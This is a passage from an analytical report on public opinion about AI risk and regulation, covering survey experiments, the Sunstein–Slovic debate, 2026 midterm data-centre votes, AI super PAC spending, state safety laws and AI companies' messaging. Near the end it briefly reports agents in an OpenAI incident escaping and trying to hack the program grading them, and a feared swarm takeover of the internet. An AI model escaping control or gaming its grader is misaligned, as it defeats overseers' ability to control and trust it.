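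A computer assigned the features at random, so safety and innovation proposals were alike on average in every respect except purpose. Any consistent difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the purpose. People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety. Because they chose exactly one proposal from each pair, this means they chose about 56% of safety proposals and 44% of innovation proposals. People also slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these two features mattered only about a quarter as much as purpose.

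The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals in a pair had the same purpose about 43% of the time. Safety could not affect the choice in those pairs, so safety proposals won exactly half the time. If *p* is the share of the time safety proposals won when the purposes differed, then (0.43 × 50%) + (0.57 × *p*) = 56%, which makes *p* about 60%.

The 60–40 preference is real but much weaker than the 77–23 split in the Axios poll. One likely reason is that the experiment presented innovation as a worthwhile goal, without a warning about mistakes. Another is that the other two features gave people reasons to choose the less safe proposal. Careless answers also pull the result towards 50–50. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, although those who passed had only slightly stronger preferences.

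Participants preferred safety to innovation by a similar margin in all three fields. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.072). Yet Chinese participants agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.40 in the United States and 4.77 in India. People can want regulation to help an industry grow or to put the state in charge of it, so general support for regulation is not a reliable measure of how much they want safety.

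#### Whether perceived risk predicts support

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a risk to society rather than an opportunity were more likely to say it requires regulation, and preferred safety to innovation more strongly. This fits Slovic's finding that people want stricter regulation of hazards they fear, but contrasts with the 2013 replication, in which perceived risk barely predicted how much safer people wanted each hazard to be. Both results can be true, because the replication compared 30 hazards, while Lundgren and Tallberg compared different people's views of AI.

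People who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected AI to affect them badly also preferred safety more strongly. Unpredictability is similar to unknown risk, which was almost unrelated to how risky Italian workers thought generative AI was. Perhaps not knowing what a technology will do makes people want precautions even when it doesn't frighten them.

That explanation is uncertain, because Lundgren and Tallberg examined perceived risk and unpredictability separately. People who find AI unpredictable probably also tend to find it risky, and perceived risk might explain the whole pattern. The researchers did not randomly assign either belief, and they asked about the risk of AI in general, so their results can't show whether fear of takeover increases support for safety rules. They found no clear connection between general support for regulation and either political ideology or trust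 in government, but people who knew more about AI were more supportive.

### Whether support survives counterarguments

Most people who answer polls about AI rules have never heard a case against them. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presents that case before asking people for their opinion. For its survey *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025, 1,202 US adults from volunteer online panels read background information and arguments, rated how convincing each argument was, and then said whether they favoured the proposal.

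The longest debate was about pre-testing. Under this proposal, the government or an independent body would test any new AI program that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance cover for a treatment. A program that failed could not go into general use. Participants read five arguments for the proposal and five against.

| Proposal | Found arguments for it convincing | Found arguments against it convincing | Favoured it at the end |
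|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing AI that makes important decisions | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% |
| Telling the government, on request, how AI was trained | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% |
| Labelling deepfakes shown in public | 83–84% | 53–57% | 80% |
| Banning deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 80% |

The most convincing argument against pre-testing was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. Since 69% found it convincing and 79% still favoured pre-testing, at least 48% must have done both. These people supported the rule despite accepting a serious objection to it, so their support is firmer than an answer given without considering drawbacks.

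Participants judged each rule only after reading the arguments, so the consultation shows that support was high afterwards, but not how many people changed their minds. Majorities also found every argument convincing, including arguments that contradict each other, so "convincing" may have meant little more than "reasonable". The case for pre-testing was more vivid than the case against it. It included thousands of people wrongly accused of benefit fraud, while the case against mentioned slower innovation and higher costs only in general terms. The case against might have persuaded more people if it had described a named company closing, or a patient dying because a test delayed a useful program.

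Another proposal would let the government audit AI programs already in use. Participants read no arguments specifically about audits, and 78% favoured the proposal. Support for pre-testing was almost the same, but participants had just read arguments about pre-testing and could apply most of them to audits.

### Which danger each rule addresses

These surveys use similar words for rules that deal with different dangers. "Testing" in the Maryland consultation means checking a loan or hiring program for bias, illegal decisions and weak security. Passing those tests would not show whether a much more powerful system would escape human control. The background text mentioned uncontrollable AI, but put it among "long term or hypothetical" concerns and separated it from the harms that pre-testing would address.

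Requiring tests of the most advanced models before release would address takeover most directly, provided the tests look for attempts to deceive people or avoid shutdown. An off switch addresses the same danger, but neither measure would do much about biased hiring. Disclosure rules and deepfake labels help people recognise AI in everyday life, but they would not restrain a system that had escaped control.

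A pause on more powerful AI would leave existing products available, so people who fear a takeover can ask the government for a pause and keep using the same map app and chatbot. The "good enough" option in Politico's poll describes this position well. A pause is also easy to support in a survey because respondents would give up only future benefits, which are harder to picture than a service they already have.

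Support for slowing AI development doesn't show which fear is behind it. In the October poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slower development could serve both aims. Safety standards would not stop a safe and obedient system from replacing workers, so people who worry mainly about their jobs could get the standards they supported and still be just as worried.

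Independent standards could cover misuse, bias and loss of control, depending on who writes them. This breadth may be one reason they are so popular, but the 86% who support them have not agreed on what the standards should prevent. A legislator responding to the poll would still have to decide which harms to prioritize.

### Whether policy should follow dread

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, thinks governments should be wary of following public fear. In "Probability Neglect" (2002), he argued that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. They may then demand expensive protection from a tiny risk and ignore larger risks that stir less emotion.

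Sunstein relied partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. Probability mattered much less to another group, who imagined a painful but harmless electric shock. Their median was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance.

In the German ratings of AI futures, a statement's perceived likelihood had almost no relation to its perceived risk, although risk should depend on likelihood. This is roughly what Sunstein would expect. But the outcomes described also differed in how harmful they were, which could hide the effect of likelihood.

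Slovic argued in a 1987 article that laypeople may lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts, one that includes legitimate concerns expert assessments leave out. He therefore objects to treating the public's view as a mistaken version of the experts' view. People may care whether those exposed to a danger agreed to it, whether those who profit also bear the risk, and whether a disaster would harm future generations, none of which is measured by a count of expected deaths.

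Even choosing what to count involves a value judgment. Slovic's example is American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths per ton of coal fell but accidental deaths per miner rose slightly. Using the same accurate death counts, someone concerned with the nation's energy supply could say that mining had become safer, and a miners' union could say that it had become more dangerous.

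Sunstein and Slovic debated whether policy should follow public fear in the *Harvard Law Review*, where Sunstein reviewed Slovic's collected papers in 2002. In 2006, Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues criticised Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, arguing that perceptions of risk often express people's views of a good society. If so, leaving decisions to experts insulated from public pressure would overrule citizens' values in the name of correcting their errors. Sunstein replied that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes.

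Slovic and Sunstein agree on more than this exchange suggests. Slovic, who helped develop the affect heuristic, accepts that feelings can mislead people, and Sunstein accepts that people can reasonably care about consent and fairness. They disagree about how much of the public's dread reflects values rather than error, and about who should decide.

#### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a country of 300 million people faces two dangers from AI. The first is a catastrophe that would kill 30 million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The second is faulty AI in billing, lending and shopping, which is certain to cost 60 million people $500 each every year, a total of $30 billion.

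The catastrophe causes 30,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 3,000 expected deaths a year. If the government values preventing a death at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the expected loss is also $30 billion a year. A rule that halved either danger would be worth $15 billion a year. On this calculation, the government should be willing to spend the same on either rule, even though the catastrophe would get far more attention.

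Now suppose citizens think losing a tenth of the country at once is worse than losing the same number of people one by one, because institutions would collapse and survivors might never recover, so they count each death in the catastrophe three times. The table gives the yearly value of halving the danger at three probabilities.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Value of halving the chance | Value if each death counts three times |
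|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 30 | $150 million | $450 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | $15 billion | $45 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 300,000 | $1.5 trillion | $4.5 trillion |

At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the extra weight makes the catastrophe rule worth three times as much as the rule against faulty billing. Adding that weight is a value judgment of the kind Slovic defends, and one can't refute it with arithmetic. At 1 in 1,000,000, the catastrophe rule is worth far less than the $15 billion from better billing, even with the extra weight. Citizens who would pay just as much for it at either probability are making the error Sunstein describes.

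An experiment could help show whether the demand for a pause comes from extra concern about catastrophes or from neglect of probability. Researchers would tell randomly chosen groups that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and ask how much each group would give up to reduce it. The amount should fall steeply as the stated chance falls if people have extra concern about catastrophes but still attend to probability, and hardly change if they neglect probability. None of the surveys on AI rules did this, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

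Emotion can also make people care too little. Slovic has argued in later work that feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths may move people little more than a thousand do. The Germans who rated the end of humanity as less bad than AI supervision of their private lives may be an extreme case of this. A government that followed feeling alone might do too little to prevent extinction.

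#### When the probability is unknown

Precautions can also cause deaths, for example by delaying medical advances. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. Suppose a pause would halve the chance of the invented catastrophe but delay treatments that would save 2,000 lives a year. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the pause would prevent 1,500 expected deaths, which is too few to justify it if all deaths count equally. If each death in the catastrophe counts as three ordinary deaths, the pause would prevent the equivalent of 4,500 and would be justified.

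However, the extra weight lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe above which the pause is worthwhile only from 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 22,500, so it changes the verdict only within that narrow range. Estimates of the real danger differ by much more than a factor of three. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade comes to about 1% a year, some 75 times the higher threshold, while some sceptics think a takeover practically impossible. For AI, the disagreement over probability could easily matter more than the one between Sunstein and Slovic.

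In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein rejected a general rule of precaution because almost every precaution creates risks of its own, but he made an exception for potential catastrophes. He thinks governments may reasonably guard against a disastrous outcome when people can't assign it a meaningful probability, as long as they consider the downsides of doing so. Independent testing of advanced models probably fits this exception, since it need not delay useful products for long. A pause of several years is harder to justify, because people could die waiting for treatments it delayed, even if the catastrophe was never going to happen.

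## Whether worry about AI changes votes and laws

Politicians have little reason to act on a fear that doesn't affect how people vote. In mid-2026, AI had very low salience, meaning that it mattered little to people compared with other issues, for example when voting. Jain discusses a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

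That leaves about 2% of voters (27 − 25) who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI in their top two issues, or 7% of those who thought extinction likely. About 4% of voters (6 − 2) ranked AI that highly without thinking extinction likely, or 5% of the other 73%. Rounding alone could produce a difference this small. Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. Most voters who ranked AI in their top two did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had other worries about AI, such as jobs.

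A voter who could pick only two issues may well have ranked AI third, so the title of Jain's video goes too far in saying these voters "don't care".

The poll came three months before the public warnings of September 2026. Later polls used different questions, but AI again ranked far behind the cost of living. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI in a survey by the Associated Press and NORC just before the November elections. In October, voters' top priorities in a Gallup poll were the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The warnings may have made AI somewhat more important to voters, but they did not make it a leading issue.

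### Distance, powerlessness and prices

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that AI's danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In their poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls showed that ending the constitutional right was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI's danger as real to voters.

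Opinion on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, also depends on distance. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters were evenly split on data centres nationally (40% to 40%), but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. People have good reasons to object more to a nearby building, such as noise, so the difference isn't purely psychological. The poll also concerns distance in space, whereas a takeover is distant in time. Researchers could test the effect of time by telling voters, at random, that specialists expect dangerous AI in either five years or fifty, then checking whether the nearer date moves AI up their list of issues.

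Voters can still rank an issue highly when it doesn't touch their daily lives. About three in ten voters in November called the state of democracy the most important issue facing the country, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Most people can't directly observe democracy weakening or an AI takeover approaching. One difference is that parties and candidates argue about democracy constantly, and until recently they said little about AI.

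Some people may also feel that they can't do anything about AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry, though, was losing his job to self-driving trucks. People who believe no candidate could prevent a takeover would have no reason to vote on the issue, however likely they thought a takeover was. Pollsters could test this explanation by asking whether the government can prevent an AI catastrophe and checking whether people who say yes rank the issue higher.

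The simplest explanation is that other problems are more urgent. Inflation has been Americans' top issue for four years, and the share who named it reached a new high in October 2026 (YouGov, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue*, 2026). In the same month, 84% of registered voters told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). These figures may include some of the worry about AI, since a voter who fears losing a job to AI can pick "the economy". Gallup found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026).

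High prices explain why AI ranks low overall, but not why people who expect extinction rank it about as low as everyone else does. Prices affect both groups, so people who expect extinction should still put AI in their top two much more often. They don't, which suggests that many of them hold the belief loosely. They tell pollsters that extinction is likely, but they don't vote or plan as if it were.

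### Neither party owns the issue

Voters who care most about AI have no obvious party to support. In the NBC News poll from early 2026, 33% of registered voters said neither party was adequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Republicans were preferred by 20% and Democrats by 19%.

In a September New York Times/Siena poll, slightly more voters trusted Republicans to handle AI than trusted Democrats (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Voters who trust one party more may still trust neither very much. In the October poll that Fortune reports, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, and 67% disapproved of how President Donald Trump was handling it.

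In the Rutgers surveys, the party with more confidence in AI has also switched since late 2024, while overall confidence barely changed and stood at 46% in August 2026. Yet similar shares of Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%) want strict regulation of AI.

Pew's surveys show a similar reversal in how people see the regulators. The table, from Gottfried and colleagues, shows the share of US adults with little or no confidence in each institution. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

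| Little or no confidence in … | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

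The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, and Democratic voters lost confidence in the government while Republican voters gained it. But more than half of each party's voters doubted that the government would regulate AI well, even when their own party held the White House. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May 2026, two-thirds of adults said government policy certainly or probably would not make sure people use AI in appropriate ways.

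Many people therefore want rules from a government they don't trust to write them. If 59% want strict regulation, as Rutgers found, and 67% lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, as Pew found, then at least 26% of adults hold both views (59 + 67 − 100), though this figure is approximate because it combines two surveys. This distrust could weaken political pressure if people expect any law to fail, but it could also strengthen that pressure. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations.

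Democrats may yet become the party most associated with the issue. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Democratic candidates also campaigned harder against data centres in the autumn.

### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm congressional elections on 3 November 2026. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres. Supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four city council decisions to rezone farmland for a data centre, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

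In these votes, what a measure would do seems to have mattered much more than whether it used the words "data center". Lundry, who built an online tracker of the votes, thinks the wording mattered. The restrictive side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words and 64% in the nine that didn't. But five of those nine were about procedure, such as requiring a public vote on large developments, and the restrictive side averaged only 51% in them. It must have averaged about 80% in the other four ((9 × 64 − 5 × 51) ÷ 4), slightly more than in the measures that named data centres. People voted heavily against particular projects (79%) and for outright bans (78%), but were lukewarm about procedures. State AI safety laws consist mostly of procedures, so they may not inspire the same turnout or enthusiasm.

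In CBS News' exit poll, majorities of Democrats (87%), independents (78%) and Republicans (62%) opposed having a data centre in their community.

#### Did the issue change votes?

Commentators disagreed about whether this hostility affected the races for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the problem voters could see. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

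Reason's majority is in the NBC News exit poll, which asked how much each issue had mattered to people's vote for Congress.

| Issue | Crucial or major factor in the vote |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| War in Iran | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centres | 56% |

People could call every issue important, and most called nearly all of them important, but only 23% called AI and data centres crucial. The Associated Press found a similar share, with about one in four voters calling AI data centres crucial, far fewer than said the same of corruption or the cost of living.

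An experiment in a survey by TrueDot.ai suggests that even these figures are too high. OpenAI, which builds data centres and would benefit if the issue looked unimportant, paid for the survey of 1,952 registered voters. TrueDot asked a random half of them how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes.

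With about 976 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points, so the 24-point gap comes from the wording. The sponsor's interest can't explain the gap, since OpenAI's money paid for both versions. The 57% is close to NBC's 56%, which suggests that TrueDot's sample was not unusual. If NBC had first let voters say that the issue played no part, its figure might also have fallen to about a third. When TrueDot asked for the single most important issue, 3% named data centres, which ranked 14th of 15.

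Candidates behaved as if the issue mattered. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio", and won the Senate seat by about five points. In August, a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had reportedly called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centres.

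These wins are weak evidence that data centres changed the outcome, because Democrats also did well elsewhere. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes Republican losses to economic issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so this could be true even if the issue changed no votes. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

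#### How much of this was fear of AI

A vote against a data centre is a poor measure of fear of takeover. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters' main concerns were energy bills, land use and local control. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. "Harms from AI" could mean lost jobs, deepfakes or extinction. NBC's question combined AI with data centres, so its 56% can't be split into opposition to AI and opposition to data centres.

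Another 28% of TrueDot's respondents said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres. This fits the idea that people feel powerless over AI, and they may have used the local measures to take back some control. Voting on the measures also took little effort, because they were already voting for Congress.

The midterms showed that opinion about AI can reach the ballot when it concerns something local, visible and expensive, and a takeover is none of these. People who fear a takeover might welcome a ban on data centres because it slows AI development, but a developer turned away by one town can build in another.

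### The AI industry's campaign money

Much of the industry's spending went through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. (It is a different organisation from the London polling firm of the same name.)

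AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The $250 million total often given in news reports also includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $170 million according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). In Ohio, the $64 million spent to keep Brown out of the Senate came from crypto groups. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) contains the widely quoted result that the side backed by AI and crypto super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. This result combines both industries, so it can't show how AI money did alone.

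The best test of whether AI regulation wins or loses votes was a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives in New York in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher.

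Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't necessarily a defeat for it. No strong candidate opposed it, so the result doesn't show whether voters would have punished one who did. It also doesn't show that Leading the Future's spending worked, since Public First spent nearly twice as much and its candidate lost. Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that all this spending had drawn more attention to AI.

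This one race took a large part of the money. Of the $50.7 million that the two networks had spent on primaries by The Intercept's count, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). (Stan's later figures for the race add up to slightly more.)

The networks were much more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups changed tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. If so, public opinion affected politics before anyone voted, by making the industry's open support a liability. But backing likely winners is also a common way to gain allies in Congress, and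 the crypto industry does the same, so the caution may have been ordinary strategy.

In the biggest exception, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. A bad year for Republicans would produce that result whatever the candidates thought about AI. Isolating the effect of AI policy would require comparing candidates of the same party, in similar districts, who took different positions on it.

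### State safety laws and public opinion

Public opinion clearly caused the local restrictions on data centres, because voters approved them directly, although ten of the 47 votes were only advisory. It is much harder to establish what caused the laws on catastrophic risk.

| Measure | What it does or would have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Require safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
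| California's SB 53 | Require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Impose similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 in return for amendments; it is due to take effect in January 2027 |
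| Ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation | Stop states from enforcing most AI laws of their own | The House passed it in May 2025, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| President Trump's order on state AI laws | Direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court; threaten some states' federal broadband money | Trump signed it in December 2025 |

SB 53 closely matches the fear of takeover. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI model that evades the control of its developer or user and thereby contributes to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. But a law can match public opinion without resulting from it. When large majorities tell pollsters they want safety standards, almost any safety law, including a much stricter one, will match their views.

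Governor Newsom vetoed one California AI bill, SB 1047, and signed another a year later, though public concern hardly changed in between. In Pew's national surveys, 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2024, and 50% were in 2025. SB 1047 was also popular in most polls that asked Californians about it, so popularity alone was not enough to get it signed. However, advocates of the bill paid for several of those polls, and a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found only 28% in favour.

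The bill changed after the veto. Newsom asked a group of academics for recommendations, and SB 53, which drew on their report, dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it. In New York, too, Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring much of it into line with California's law. Public opinion may have encouraged legislators to propose both laws and made it awkward for the governors to block every version, but negotiation with the industry and advice from specialists better explain what the laws require.

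Both governors signed before the increase in pessimism that Quinnipiac recorded between April 2025 and March 2026 was fully visible, and long before the warnings of September 2026. Neither the increase nor the warnings influenced these two laws, but they could influence later ones.

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people across New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results voted more in line with their constituents. Repeating the experiment with an AI safety bill would show whether legislators also respond to voters on AI, where voters usually agree with a policy but don't rank it highly.

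### Attempts to override state laws

Fear of extinction played at most a small part in the Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI regulation, though the vote looks like the clearest victory for public opinion. The ban would have blocked laws such as SB 53, and its opponents had many motives. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep their states' powers. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the effort to remove the ban, was chiefly concerned with protecting children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy.

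Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again in late 2025 and failed to get it into the annual defence bill. Trump then signed his order, which has to rely on lawsuits and pressure over funding because only Congress or the courts can set state laws aside. In November 2026, Leading the Future was still campaigning for national rules that would override those laws.

Voters' lack of interest in the details may matter more than their opinions. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws can put it in a long budget or defence bill, where few people will notice it, and present it as a way to get one clear national standard. The groups that defeated such a ban were paying attention because they had something specific to lose.

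### Trump's changing statements

Trump's statements about AI risk varied in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). He still opposed slowing development because China might gain an advantage. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

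Trump may have softened his tone because he was losing voters over AI. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how he was handling it, and an election was close. But he may instead have been responding to the heads of leading AI companies, who were also calling for a slowdown that autumn. His poor rating on AI may also mostly reflect his general unpopularity, in which case a new position on AI would have gained him little.

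Trump's policy changed less than his language. On 19 November, after his party had lost control of Congress, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Voter pressure may have influenced him in October, but not enough for him to support the independent safety standards that 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted.

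## How AI companies speak about danger and everyday use

Companies that build AI warn governments that it could cause a catastrophe, while selling it to the public as a helper with email and travel. For example, on 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it would not release its next model because of safety concerns. The next day it launched Dots, a line of always-on assistants that schedule meetings and book flights, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Each assistant appears as a brightly coloured character with a name such as Iggy or Alfred.

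Governments may ignore a company's warning if it is mild, but a strong warning may make customers wonder why they should give that company access to their inbox. Companies can partly avoid this problem by warning about future systems while advertising present ones. But AI agents were behind the incident that prompted many of the September warnings, and Dots are agents too, so it is getting harder to distinguish the dangerous system from the helpful one.

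### What the companies tell people

Company leaders have warned of extinction for years. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. It contained no explanation of how AI would kill people and no proposal for a particular law.

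Amodei was far more specific in September 2026, when he gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, in that summer's OpenAI incident, the escaped agents had acted as a swarm and had even tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

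In the same essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek a global agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself.

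Consumer advertising mostly presents AI as an ordinary tool. In June 2026 OpenAI ran retro-style advertisements to make its brand better known before a possible stock market listing, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026). Meta promotes its Muse assistant with a mascot called Jolly, who wears a headband when helping with workouts and headphones when shopping online. The advertising tracker MediaRadar estimates that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and others have spent $936 million advertising AI products in the United States since 2023, according to the Chinese news site iFeng, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. More than half of that was spent in the first eight months of 2026. Spending averaged at least $58 million a month in that period, compared with at most $13 million a month in the previous three years if the count starts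 in January 2023.

In July 2026, Anthropic released an unusual advertisement about "hard questions". As Dmytro Syzov (2026) describes it for InternetUA, the advertisement opens on a burning house, then shows a crowd under facial recognition, a homeless person asleep in the street and rows of gravestones, while voices ask whether people can trust AI and who will hit the brakes. OpenAI's Sam Altman joked that he had thought it was satire.

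Companies also stress benefits and competition with China. Amodei opens both essays with medicine, and in the first he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds these openings frustrating because Amodei asserts that AI can turn out well but hardly argues for it. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". OpenAI made a similar argument in March 2025, when it told the White House that the United States could lose its lead over China under heavy regulation.

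A promise of benefits from AI can also sound like a threat, because someone who believes an AI company's employees about scientific discoveries has reason to believe them about jobs too. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey comparing the company's staff with the American public. It covered 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, according to a summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

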